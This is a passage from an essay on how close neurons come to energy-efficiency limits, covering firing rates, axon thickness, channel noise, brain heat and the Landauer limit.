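If sending the result took no energy, F would be zero and the best N would be about 3. A neuron that fires after three inputs knows very little, but it gets the most information for its energy. With a large F, it makes sense to gather more inputs first, because a poor estimate would take nearly as much energy to send as a good one. The maximum occurs where

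F = cN(ln N − 1)

so an optimum at 2,500 transmissions requires a fixed cost nearly seven times the cost of computing. Levy and Calvert's own function has more terms, and their ratio of 35 doesn't fit directly into this one. But the logic explains why they need both costs to predict the number of synapses, and how an expensive axon can justify an expensive computation.

They obtain two predictions for the number of transmissions needed to fire a neuron, about 2,500 and about 2,000. If a neuron's inputs fire as often as it does, each synapse receives one spike between successive output spikes, so the number of transmissions is the number of synapses multiplied by the chance that each one transmits. The fragment of human cortex that Google Research mapped had over 9,000 synapses per neuron, and according to Quanta Magazine a synapse transmits about 20 per cent of the time. This gives about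 1,800 transmissions, which is close to the predictions. Lennie's figures of 17,500 synapses and a 50 per cent chance give 8,750.

Unlike most claims about economical neurons, this one gives a numerical value for an optimum. However, the anatomical estimates vary by a factor of nearly five, so the agreement is encouraging but not decisive.

### The price of a bit

Insect eyes allow a more direct measurement of the energy needed to transmit information, because researchers can precisely control the light that reaches the cells. In 1998, Simon Laughlin and colleagues recorded from light receptors in the blowfly's retina and from the neurons they connect to. These cells signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. Laughlin's team used the recordings to calculate how many bits the signals carried and how much ATP the cells needed to pump the ions back. Sending one bit took about 10,000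 ATP molecules across a single synapse, and between one and ten million through a whole receptor or neuron.

Karbowski puts the figure for a synapse at about 10⁵ kT, where kT is the natural unit of thermal energy at the brain's temperature. That is roughly 150,000 times the Landauer limit. A synapse uses even more energy to acquire one bit by learning, about 5 × 10⁶ kT.

The whole cell needs more energy per bit than a single synapse because it sends the same message through many synapses to average out their noise. Suppose one synapse's signal is as strong as its noise. Each reading of it then conveys ½ log₂(1 + 1), or half a bit, by the standard formula for a noisy channel. A hundred such synapses in parallel have a hundred times the signal-to-noise ratio, so reading them together conveys ½ log₂(101), or 3.3 bits. Energy use rises a hundredfold but information less than sevenfold, so each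 bit takes about 15 times as much energy.

In 2007, Jeremy Niven, Laughlin and a colleague found a similar pattern when they compared the light receptors of four fly species. The receptors of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* could transmit about 200 bits a second in bright light, and those of a large flesh fly about 1,000. Receptors that could transmit more bits a second used more energy per bit as well as more in total. But any one cell used less energy per bit as the light grew brighter. A receptor needs about a fifth of its maximum power even in the dark, and in bright light it spreads this fixed amount of energy over more bits.

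Large, fast-flying insects therefore use a lot of energy for vision, which would be wasted in a fly that didn't need such capable eyes. Selection should therefore act strongly against unused capacity. The measurements clearly show the trade-off between capacity and energy use, but they don't show that any of the four species has exactly the capacity that suits its way of life.

### How often a neuron should fire

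The same reasoning applies to firing rates. In 1996, Levy and Robert Baxter asked how often a neuron should fire if it is to convey as much information as possible for its energy. They divided time into short intervals, in each of which a neuron either fires or stays silent. If it fires in a fraction p of them, independently each time, the most information it can convey per interval is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

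A neuron can convey the most information per interval, one bit, when its probability of firing, p, is 0.5. A neuron that nearly always fires conveys as little information as one that almost never fires, because both are easy to predict.

Now let a silent interval use 1 unit of energy and an interval with a spike use r units. The average energy per interval is

E = (1 − p) + rp

To find the p that makes H/E as large as possible, set its derivative to zero, which means that H′E = HE′. Here H′ is log₂((1 − p)/p) and E′ is r − 1. When these are multiplied out, most of the terms cancel and leave

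log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or p = (1 − p)ʳ

If a spike uses no more energy than silence, r is 1 and the best p is 0.5, as before. The more energy a spike uses relative to silence, the less often the neuron should fire.

| Energy of a spike relative to silence (r) | Best p | Bits per interval | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
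| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0076 | 0.0020 |

When r is 100, a neuron that fires in about 3 per cent of intervals conveys a fifth as much information as it would at the firing rate that conveys the most, but about two and a half times as much per unit of energy. Lennie applied the result to whole populations of neurons and concluded that about 3 per cent of them should be active at once.

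At 200 intervals a second, a p of 0.033 means a firing rate of about 7 spikes a second. Quanta Magazine reports similar figures from Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar: a neuron would convey the most information at about 250 spikes a second and the most information per ATP at fewer than 10, while the actual average is about 4. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes a second in rodents.

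By Lennie's figures, a human cortical neuron uses 860 million ATP molecules a second to maintain its resting voltage, or 4.3 million in 5 milliseconds. A spike uses 2.4 billion, so r is about 560 and the best rate is 1.7 spikes a second. The choice of interval makes little difference, since the best rate is 2.2 spikes a second for 1 millisecond and 1.5 for 10 milliseconds. But Lennie's best estimate is that the cortex has only enough energy for 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, and at that rate a neuron would get about half the possible information per ATP. The corrected estimate of the energy used by a spike is lower, which would raise both the best rate and the rate the cortex has enough energy for.

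Neurons clearly don't fire at the rate that would convey the most information, and the need to save energy explains why. It's much harder to show that they fire at the most economical rate, because a wide range of rates is almost equally economical. With Lennie's figures, any rate from 0.8 to 4 spikes a second gives at least 94 per cent of the best possible bits per ATP. Selection would barely favour one of those rates over another, so a measured rate in that range is weak evidence that neurons fire at the optimal one. The model also assumes that every pattern of spikes is equally useful to the cells that receive it, which nobody has shown.

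### Cheap spikes and wasteful ones

The energy wasted by a single spike is easier to assess, since physics sets a minimum for a given membrane and voltage change. The membrane in Levy and colleagues' example has a capacitance of 300 picofarads, so raising its voltage by 100 millivolts takes at least 190 million sodium ions. The pumps need about 62 million ATP molecules to remove them. Any sodium beyond this minimum is wasted. Most of the waste occurs as the voltage falls, if sodium channels are still open when potassium starts to leave, because the two flows of positive charge then cancel.

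In the squid's giant axon, the overlap makes the total sodium entry about four times the minimum, but the axon rarely fires, so the excess uses little energy overall. Attwell and Laughlin used this factor of four in 2001. In 2009, Henrik Alle and colleagues found a factor of only 1.3 in thin, unmyelinated axons from the rat hippocampus. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, cites a measurement only 25 per cent above the minimum.

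Some mammalian neurons are less efficient. Also in 2009, Brett Carter and Bruce Bean measured sodium entry in several kinds of mouse neuron and found that fast-spiking cells let in about twice the minimum. These include the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum and some of the cortex's inhibitory neurons.

Hasenstaub, Otte and colleagues (2010), in *Metabolic cost as a unifying principle governing neuronal biophysics*, attribute this extra energy use to speed. To fire rapidly, a neuron must end each spike quickly, so its potassium channels have to open before its sodium channels have finished closing. In their model, speeding up the potassium channels to double the maximum rate from 100 to 200 spikes a second roughly doubled the energy per spike. Adding sodium channels could achieve the same rate, but multiplied the energy by 20.

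They tested part of the model in living neurons. They blocked a cell's sodium channels with a poison and had a computer inject the current that simulated channels would have let through, adjusting it to the cell's voltage from moment to moment. They could then change the speed and number of the simulated channels and measure the result. As the model predicted, spikes used less energy when the channels closed faster, and adding channels made the cell faster but increased the energy its spikes used.

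Real neurons seem to use the more energy-efficient way of firing fast. Fast-firing inhibitory cells in the cortex contain ten times as much messenger RNA for one fast potassium channel as slower cells do, but show no sign of a larger sodium current. Weakly electric fish provide even better evidence. Their electric organs discharge between 50 and 200 times a second, and the fish with faster potassium channels also have sodium channels that close faster. The fish could discharge rapidly without the faster sodium channels, but they would use more energy.

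Hasenstaub and colleagues conclude that ion channels "minimize energy expenditure" within each neuron's normal range of firing. Their results are good evidence for the weaker claim that selection has reduced the energy spikes use, because they predicted which way channels should differ between cells but not how fast any particular channel should be. The most economical neurons use 1.25 times the minimum sodium, so better timing of the channels would save them little. But that minimum is calculated for a given membrane area and spike height, and a neuron with less membrane, or one that could use a smaller spike, would need less sodium.

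### Synapses that usually fail

Most synapses release no transmitter when a spike arrives, even though the spike itself uses a lot of energy. This saves both the transmitter and the larger amount of energy needed to reverse the currents it would cause in the receiving cell. The loss of information may also be small, because a neuron with thousands of inputs can't pass on everything they convey in a single spike anyway.

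*Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* tests this idea in a simulated network that learns to recognise objects in images. The network needs only a little of the information in each image, and it obtained more useful information per unit of energy when its synapses failed at random than when they were perfectly reliable. To show that real synapses fail at the best rate, researchers would have to predict that rate for a particular type of synapse and compare it with the measured rate. Small synapses might instead fail often simply because they are small.

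### Vision in hungry mice

Mice can reduce the energy their neurons use when food is scarce. In 2022, Padamsey and colleagues found that currents at excitatory synapses had weakened in the visual cortex of food-restricted mice, which cut the ATP those currents used by 29 per cent. The neurons still fired about as often as before because their resting voltage moved closer to the threshold and their membranes leaked less, so a given current had more effect.

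The saving made vision less precise. With a smaller gap between rest and threshold, random fluctuations were more likely to trigger a spike. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to lines at a certain angle, and in the hungry mice they responded to a 32 per cent broader range of angles. The mice were also worse at telling similar patterns apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, brought the precision back, so the change was apparently a regulated response and not just damage from hunger.

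This is some of the clearest evidence that neurons trade energy against performance. It also shows that well-fed mice use more energy in their visual cortex than they need to keep the neurons firing, and that the extra energy makes their vision sharper. When energy is scarcer, the brain gives up some precision to save energy, as an efficient system should. But Padamsey and colleagues didn't calculate the best possible precision at each level of energy use, so the brain could fall well short of the Pareto front both when food is plentiful and when it is scarce.

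### Cheaper neurons in other brains

Comparing species can reveal energy savings that experiments within one species would miss. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* reports that glucose use per neuron differed by only 40 per cent across six mammal species, all rodents or primates, including humans. This could mean that mammalian neurons have all reached the same minimum energy use, or that they all inherited the same inefficient design.

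Evidence from birds makes the second possibility more likely. In 2022, Kaya von Eugen and colleagues measured glucose use in the brains of awake pigeons and found that a pigeon neuron uses about a third as much as the average mammalian one. Birds also pack their neurons more densely, so many fit in a small head. Body temperature doesn't explain the lower glucose use, because pigeons are warmer than mammals, and warmth normally speeds up chemical reactions and increases energy use.

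The pigeon result shows that evolution can build a neuron that uses much less energy, but not that a mammal could think as well with neurons like these. The comparison is per neuron, not per bit or per task. Smaller cells with shorter branches have less membrane to charge, but they may also have fewer synapses and do less. If a pigeon neuron does as much work as a mouse neuron, mammalian neurons are far less efficient than living cells can be, but nobody has measured how much information the two kinds convey for the same energy.

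Some mammals' neurons may have room for savings too. MIT News describes a comparison of neurons from a range of mammals in which larger neurons had more ion channels for their area in nearly every species. Human neurons were the exception, with far fewer than their size would predict. Fewer channels mean fewer ions to pump back, so human neurons could be saving energy in a way that other mammals' neurons don't. But the researchers inferred the saving from the number of channels, and a direct test would need to measure how much ATP the cells use and how well they function.

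## Why neurons are large and slow

Neurons are much larger and slower than transistors. A typical axon in the cortex is 300 nanometres thick, while modern transistors have features of 14 nanometres or less. Natural selection hasn't made neurons smaller and faster, in large part because, in living tissue, a smaller neuron is noisier and a faster one needs more space and energy.

### Where the time goes

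Every electrical signal in a neuron changes the voltage across a membrane, which takes time because the membrane stores charge. Under a steady current, the voltage moves 63 per cent of the way to its final value in one time constant, which is the membrane's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function* (Betancourt and Machta, 2026) uses 1 millisecond as a typical value. Shrinking the cell doesn't shorten the time constant, because a smaller membrane stores less charge but also has fewer channels to carry current. A neuron could halve its time constant by keeping twice as many channels open at rest, but it would then leak about twice as many ions, and its pumps would use about twice the energy to return them.

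During a spike, so many channels open that the membrane charges in a fraction of a millisecond, and the speed of the channels themselves starts to matter. A channel senses voltage through the charged ions near it, and their number fluctuates constantly as they jostle about. To tell a real change from a random one, the channel has to average over time. Betancourt and Machta calculate the error in its estimate as

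δV ≈ V₀ / √(t/τ)

where t is the time spent averaging, τ is about a nanosecond (the time salt water takes to cancel out stray charge) and V₀ is 180 to 900 millivolts, depending on the size of the part that senses the voltage. Halving the error takes four times as long. Detecting a change of 10 millivolts, roughly what matters in a spike, takes between 0.3 and 8 microseconds.

In laboratory recordings, sodium channels respond to a change of this size in about 100 microseconds. Channels at the gaps in myelin must respond within about 10 microseconds, judging by how quickly a spike travels from one gap to the next. Real channels are therefore within about a factor of ten of the limit, which suggests selection has little room to make them faster without making them less accurate. But the calculation assumes that a channel works by sensing the charge around it, and Betancourt and Machta can't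 rule out a different kind of sensor with less noise.

At a synapse, the transmitter also has to diffuse across the gap between the cells. The time this takes grows with the square of the distance. A small molecule crosses a 20-nanometre gap in about a microsecond, but would need most of a second to diffuse 20 micrometres, roughly the width of a cell body. The delay at a typical synapse is several hundred microseconds, and most of it comes before diffusion, while calcium channels open and the packets of transmitter empty.

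### Thicker axons are faster

Over longer distances, most of the delay comes from the axon. In a bare axon, a spike advances because current flows along the salty core and charges the membrane ahead. A thicker core carries current more easily, since its resistance falls with the square of the diameter, d. But a thicker axon also has more membrane to charge, in proportion to d. The distance that current spreads before most of it leaks away is

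λ = √(dRₘ / 4Rᵢ)

where Rₘ is the resistance of a unit area of membrane and Rᵢ is the resistivity of the fluid in the core. The time constant doesn't depend on thickness, so the spike's speed is roughly proportional to λ, and therefore to the square root of the diameter. Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, cites 2.3 metres a second for an axon 1 micrometre thick. By the square-root rule, a typical cortical axon of 0.3 micrometres conducts at about 1.3 metres a second.

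In myelinated axons, signal speed is proportional to diameter, according to *Myelinated axon physiology and regulation of neural circuit function*. Thicker myelinated axons tend to have thicker insulation, and the gaps in the insulation tend to be farther apart, so the current travels farther in about the same time.

| Increase in speed | Bare axon: diameter | Bare axon: cross-section | Myelinated axon: diameter | Myelinated axon: cross-section |
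|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 16 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 81 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10,000 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Doubling the speed of a bare axon takes 16 times the space for the same length. It also takes four times the membrane, so each spike uses about four times the energy. To reach 100 metres a second, a bare axon would have to be almost 2 millimetres thick, whereas a myelinated one can be less than 20 micrometres thick. But myelin takes up space too, and most axons in the brain and spinal cord thinner than about 0.5 micrometres don't have any.

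How thick should an axon be? Chklovskii and Stepanyants, in *Branching Law for Axons*, look for the thickness that minimises the combined cost of volume and delay. A simple version of the cost for each unit of length is

ad² + b/dᵛ

where a is the price of volume, b is the price of delay, and v is 0.5 for bare axons and 1 for myelinated ones. The cost is lowest when dᵛ⁺² is proportional to b/a. Nobody knows either price, so the formula could justify an axon of any thickness. But a delay in the main trunk holds up the signals to both branches, so the trunk's b should be the sum of theirs. The unknown prices then cancel, which leaves a rule about the thickness of the trunk (d₀) and its branches (d₁ and d₂):

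d₀ᵛ⁺² = d₁ᵛ⁺² + d₂ᵛ⁺²

If a bare axon splits into two equal branches, for instance, each should be 76 per cent as thick as the trunk. Chklovskii (2003) found that the rule agreed satisfactorily with published anatomical data. This is better evidence than a similar agreement from an explanation with adjustable parameters, but it tests only the relative thickness of an axon's parts, which could still all be too thick or all too thin.

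### Why axons can't be much thinner

Thinner axons would save both space and energy, as Castelvecchi, in *Faster, Smaller, Better*, points out. The main obstacle is that ion channels open at random. With many channels, the random openings largely average out. White, Rubinstein and Kay, in *Channel noise in neurons*, give the size of the fluctuations in current, relative to the average current, as

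√((1 − p) / Np)

where N is the number of channels and p is the chance that each one is open. If p is 0.5, the current through 10,000 channels fluctuates by about 1 per cent and the current through 100 by about 10 per cent. With 60 sodium channels per square micrometre, a 1-micrometre length of axon has about 190 of them if the axon is 1 micrometre thick, but only 19 if it is 0.1 micrometres thick.

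Each channel also has a larger effect in a thin axon, because the core's high resistance stops the current from escaping along it. With typical values for the membrane and core, a single sodium channel that stayed open would raise the voltage by about 0.9 millivolts in an axon 1 micrometre thick, 9 millivolts at 0.2 micrometres and 22 millivolts at 0.1. A rise of about 15 millivolts is enough to trigger a spike, so in the thinnest of these axons a single channel opened by heat could set off a false spike if it stayed open long enough to charge the membrane.

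Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, simulated axons with randomly opening channels. Axons less than 0.1 micrometres in diameter produced more than five false spikes a second. Doubling or halving the density of channels made little difference.

Faisal, Laughlin and John White published a fuller study in 2005, using data from squid axons and rodent cortical axons. BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear* quotes their result that false spikes become significant, meaning more than one every 50 seconds, at a diameter of 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres. Below that, the rate rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner, according to *Axon size matters*, a short report on the study. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) puts the diameter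 at which communication breaks down at 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The corresponding limit for a cell body is a diameter of about 3 micrometres.

The thinnest known axons are about 0.1 micrometres thick, which is the minimum the model predicts. Lack of space doesn't explain this minimum, because the necessary molecules would fit into an axon of 0.06 micrometres if it didn't need sodium channels. This match is some of the strongest evidence that part of a neuron is close to a limit, since the model used the measured properties of channels and wasn't adjusted to fit the anatomy. The limit could be different for channels quite unlike the known ones.

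Most axons are thicker than this. A typical cortical axon of 0.3 micrometres has nine times the cross-section of one at the limit, so the limit alone can't explain its size. The 2007 simulations suggest that axons are thicker partly because spikes lose timing precision in thin ones. Faisal and Laughlin gave a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres thick the same input 60 times. The timing of a given spike varied by 0.38 milliseconds where it began and by about 0.6 milliseconds after it had travelled 2 millimetres. Some spikes arrived early because channels ahead of them had already opened by chance. Over that distance, the information in each spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6, although fewer than 1 per cent of spikes failed to arrive.

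Axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres were reliable in the simulations. Nobody has measured the effect properly in the thinnest axons, because it is hard to get an electrode inside them. But in myelinated cat and frog axons several micrometres thick, spike times varied by only about 0.01 milliseconds.

Small cell bodies have similar problems. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* describes simulated compartments that produced more than 10 false spikes a second when they were less than 5 micrometres across, and 30 a second below 2 micrometres. Each spike used little energy, but the false spikes reduced the information the compartments conveyed. The calculations also suggest that compartments this small wouldn't have room for enough mitochondria, which make most of a cell's ATP, to power their spikes.

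### Why a few axons are thick

Perge, Niven and colleagues (2012), in *Why Do Axons Differ in Caliber?*, think that saving time, the usual explanation for thick axons, accounts for only some of them. They surveyed 16 groups of fibres in guinea pigs, rats, monkeys, locusts and octopuses, with diameters from about 0.1 to 10 micrometres. If saving time were the main purpose, the thickest axons should be on the longest routes. But the thickest mammalian axons in the survey, averaging 2.9 micrometres, came from the balance organs of the inner ear, which are only 5 to 7 millimetres from their targets. Three other bundles in the guinea pig shared almost the same mix of diameters, even though one was nearly five times as long as another.

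Thickness seemed to depend more on how often an axon fires. The cerebellum's parallel fibres, which average 0.16 micrometres across, are mostly silent, while the thick fibres from the balance organs fire 60 to 80 times a second or more. Parallel fibres conduct at only about 0.25 metres a second, slower than the square-root rule implies, but they are so short that a spike reaches the end in about 10 milliseconds.

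An axon has to fire more than twice as often to convey twice as much information, because each spike conveys less as spikes become more frequent. If diameter rises in proportion to firing rate, as Perge and colleagues suggest, the axon's volume must more than quadruple. Two thin axons could convey the same information in less than half the space. A thick axon is therefore worth having only when the receiving cell doesn't have time to combine the information from several thin ones. This would explain why most axons are thin.

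Thin axons also perform poorly during rapid firing. The amount of sodium that enters with each spike depends on the area of the membrane, but the sodium spreads through the volume inside, so its concentration rises more in a thin fibre. For fibres of typical thickness, Karbowski calculates a rise of about 0.4 millimolar per spike, from a resting level of about 12, and the pumps take several seconds to clear it. *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing* reports that small axons in the mouse optic nerve weakened more than large ones during rapid firing, and attributes the difference to this build-up of sodium.

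The link between diameter and firing rate is still tentative. Perge and colleagues had firing rates for only nine types of axon, and most of those rates did not come from animals behaving naturally. There are also exceptions. The motor neurons with the thickest axons fire less often than those with thin ones, which Perge and colleagues explain by the much larger number of synapses a thick axon has to supply. They may be right, but Gould and Lewontin objected to adding a new purpose for each exception in this way.

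### Bigger parts and longer wires

Thickening one axon makes others longer, because axons and cell bodies share the same space. Suppose a block of grey matter contains a fixed volume of cell bodies, synapses and blood vessels, plus a volume W of wire, which makes a total of V. If the wires get thicker, signals travel faster, but the block swells and every wire has to reach further. The length of each wire grows as V^(1/3), and its thickness is proportional to the square root of W divided by its length. Since speed grows with the square root of thickness, the average delay is proportional to

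V^(5/12) × W^(−1/4)

This is smallest when W is three-fifths of V. With less wire, the signals are too slow, and with more, the distances are too long. Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues reached this result in 2002, and it is close to the real proportion of about two-thirds given by Karbowski.

The match is impressive because the calculation has no adjustable numbers. But the optimum is very flat, as it is for firing rates. By the same formula, delays in a block that was 40 or 80 per cent wire would be less than 5 per cent longer than the minimum, so the need to save energy or make room for more synapses could easily change the proportion of wire.

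The problem gets worse as brains grow. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which sit further apart and need longer axons. To keep delays from growing, the axons would have to be thicker, which would push the neurons even further apart. Scientific American gives the example of the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's two halves. If its axons thickened enough to keep the crossing time constant, they would force the halves apart and cancel the gain in speed.

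Karbowski uses the standard formula for white matter, which consists mostly of long-distance axons:

white matter = 0.166 × (grey matter)^1.23

with both volumes in cubic centimetres. A mouse has 0.11 cubic centimetres of cortical grey matter, so white matter should make up about 9 per cent of its cortex. A human has about 680, which puts the share at 43 per cent. More and more of a growing brain is wire, and signals still take longer to cross it.

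Primates partly avoid the problem because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. By Scientific American's figures, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Since primate neurons are made of the same basic materials as those of other large mammals, the latter must be bigger than physics requires, although their size may benefit those animals in ways that a neuron count doesn't measure.

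### Heat and blood supply

Packing neurons more tightly also concentrates their heat. The brain gets rid of most of the heat produced deep inside it through the blood, which arrives slightly cooler than the tissue. In Karbowski's model, the deep part of a large brain is warmer than the incoming blood by

power / (blood flow × heat capacity of blood)

Blood flows through a human brain at about 11 cubic centimetres a second, and warming each cubic centimetre by one degree takes about 4 joules. Karbowski estimates that the sodium pumps in human grey matter produce 5.5 watts of heat, which would warm the blood by about 0.13 degrees. Even 20 watts would warm it by less than half a degree. The measured temperature difference is also small. Near its surface, the brain is cooler than the blood, so the blood warms it.

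Thinner fibres would produce more heat, because the same volume of tissue would contain more membrane to pump ions across. Karbowski calculated how thin axons could become before the deep brain was 5 degrees warmer than the blood, which is about where damage begins. Even at the worst firing rate, the limit was 0.026 micrometres. Channel noise makes axons useless at about four times that thickness, so heat doesn't set their minimum size. Heat doesn't seem to limit the size of brains either. In Karbowski's model, a brain's temperature hardly depends on its size, and brains could be heavier than the largest known ones, which weigh about 5 kilograms.

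### Is slowness the efficient choice?

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is slow because that is the best use of its energy, which he takes to be about 10 watts. If N synapses each handle f events a second, and each event uses energy E, the power is

P = NfE

With 200 trillion synapses and one event a second at each, 10 watts allows 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per event. Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the minimum energy per event. If so, a brain that ran a thousand times faster would need 10 kilowatts, and a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. To stay within 10 watts, the thousandfold faster brain could have only a thousandth as many synapses.

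Synapses store what the brain has learned as well as processing signals, so the size and slowness of neurons also reflect a choice between speed and memory. A machine can read a small memory very often or a huge one rarely, for about the same energy. Cannell thinks the huge memory is more useful, because anything that learns has to store a record of its experience. He estimates that a human brain can store about as much information as the senses deliver over a lifetime, once that information is compressed. He also points out that electronic switches could run at the brain's low voltages and still be a thousand times faster, so low voltage alone doesn't explain why neurons are slow.

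Cannell's argument explains why neurons fire rarely, but not why each signal takes so long to arrive. P depends on the number of events a second, and a brain could handle the same number with much shorter delays. An animal whose neurons still fired once a second, but whose spikes travelled at 100 metres a second instead of 1, would react sooner with the same memory. But a faster axon has to be thicker, which takes more space and energy. Slow conduction may therefore still be best for an animal, but because of how axons work, not because of Cannell's trade-off between speed and memory, which would apply to any computer. His argument also depends on E being close to its minimum, which is a separate question.

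Cannell's figures for heat are less convincing because he assumes that the brain loses heat only by radiation. On that assumption, 10 watts would bring it to about the boiling point of water. At the same power, a brain with a tenth of the radius would reach about 1,180 kelvin, and one with a hundredth of the radius about 3,750 kelvin. He takes this as a reason the brain isn't smaller, though he acknowledges that real brains have active cooling.

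One critic on LessWrong objected that the radiation formula is irrelevant because brains and chips lose heat by contact with something cooler. The critic also argued that shrinking might not change the temperature. If a brain is half as wide, its wires are half as long and use half the energy. Its surface is a quarter as large, so twice as much heat has to pass through each square centimetre, but the heat also has half as far to travel, and the two effects cancel. The critic was not confident about the last step.

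Cannell replied that he had meant the temperatures only to indicate how much cooling a brain needs. He also pointed out that shorter wires don't reduce the energy synapses use. If a brain had a tenth of the radius, the heat passing through each square centimetre of its surface would rise tenfold for wires and a hundredfold for synapses.

He is right about the synapses, but surface area is a poor guide to how well a brain sheds heat, because blood cools it from the inside. In Karbowski's formula, a smaller brain with the same power and the same total blood flow would be no hotter. But a brain with a tenth of the radius would have a thousandth of the volume, so 11 cubic centimetres of blood a second would have to pass through about 1.2 cubic centimetres of tissue, more than any living tissue could take. Cooling would therefore prevent the brain from shrinking that much, but so would channel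 noise, since axons of 0.3 micrometres would shrink to 0.03. Neither fact shows that heat determines the brain's actual size.

### Limits of physics and limits of salt water

Some of these constraints would apply to any computer. Heat makes every small component noisy, and electric charge comes in whole units. According to Scientific American, transistors with features below 10 nanometres can behave unpredictably because a single boron atom is present or missing. Neurons have a similar problem at a size at least ten times larger, because a single channel lets through enough current to disturb a thin axon. Laughlin told the magazine that cells could use stiffer channels that heat wouldn't open so easily, but controlling them would take more energy.

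The link between speed and thickness depends much more on the material. Betancourt and Machta use a conductivity of 1 siemens per metre for the fluid in and around neurons, while copper's is about 60 million. With typical values, the formula for λ implies that current spreads about 0.4 millimetres along a bare axon 0.3 micrometres thick before most of it leaks away. With a copper core of the same thickness, it would spread about 3 metres. A signal could then cross the whole brain without channels to rebuild it on the way, so a thin axon could be fast. Charging the membrane would still take energy.

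Cells don't build metal wires, and myelin is the best substitute vertebrates have evolved. It makes axons far faster for their size without changing the salt water inside. Comparing axons with metal wires therefore shows how much the material limits their speed. The thinnest axons and the fastest ion channels show how close natural selection can get to the limits of the materials available to cells.

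## How far the brain is from the thermodynamic limit on computation

A metal wire outperforms an axon because copper conducts better than salt water, but thermodynamics also sets a limit that applies whatever a computer is made of. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing information always releases heat, according to Physics World. The least heat that erasing one bit can release, now called the Landauer limit, is

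kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One molecule of ATP supplies about 28 times that. Yudkowsky thinks the brain uses about half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, while Cannell thinks it uses perhaps ten times more than a conventional computer of its size would need.

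### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit is anything with two distinguishable states, such as a particle in either the left or the right half of a box. Erasing the bit means putting the particle on the left, say, wherever it was before, which reduces two possible states to one. Entropy is k times the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in, so the bit's entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy never falls, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

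In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. Adding k ln 2 of entropy to surroundings at temperature T therefore takes kT ln 2 of heat. A brain could store some of the entropy in its own molecules for a while, but because it never stops processing information, it eventually has to pass the entropy on to the blood and skull. So T should be body temperature, even when the air outside is colder.

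Ordinary computing erases bits constantly. Two 8-bit numbers take up 16 bits and their sum about 8, so a machine that keeps only the sum has erased about 8 bits. Brains discard far more than that. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons reach the eyes, and the brain has to reduce the information they carry to a decision to dodge left or right.

*Landauer's Principle* (2016), an online notebook entry, calls the result "somewhat disputed", and Riedel agrees that whether its assumptions hold in the real world is a subtle question. But nearly all the people who disagree about how close brains are to the limit accept the limit itself, and their disagreement is about what to compare with it.

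### What 10 watts could pay for

Cannell assumes that the brain runs on 10 watts, between the 20 watts it takes in as glucose and the roughly 6 watts that reach its cells as ATP. At the Landauer limit, 10 watts is enough for about 3.4 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If the brain handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second, that is 34 million erasures per event. So if a synaptic event does the work of erasing a single bit, the brain uses 34 million times the minimum energy.

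The answer changes enormously with the unit of work:

| What counts as the brain's work | Bits per second | Joules per bit | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes, at 6 bits each and one a second per neuron | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.5 billion |
| Synaptic events, at 1 bit each | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹³ | 34 million |
| Synaptic events, at 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million |
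| ATP molecules, at 1 bit each | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 28 |

In the row for ATP, every molecule that a neuron uses counts as a step in a computation. Any cell would look efficient by this measure, because few of its molecules could count as wasted. Levy and Calvert's factor of a hundred million falls between the rows for spikes and synaptic events. It covers only the cortex and only what they class as computation.

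Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is in the same broad range, but *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* does not derive it, and only mentions the thousands of ions that neurons have to pump before stating the result. To get half a million from 10 watts and 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, each event would have to be equivalent to erasing about 67 bits. That number is not absurd, but the essay gives no reason to choose it over 1 or 1,000.

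Physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted were confident that the brain is far from the thermodynamic limit. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the limit, partly because most of what happens in a cell, such as maintenance, releases heat without computing anything. He also noted that the nerves that make a leg kick use far more energy than the limit requires for the few bits that specify how hard to kick, and that some cells use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to convey about 5 bits.

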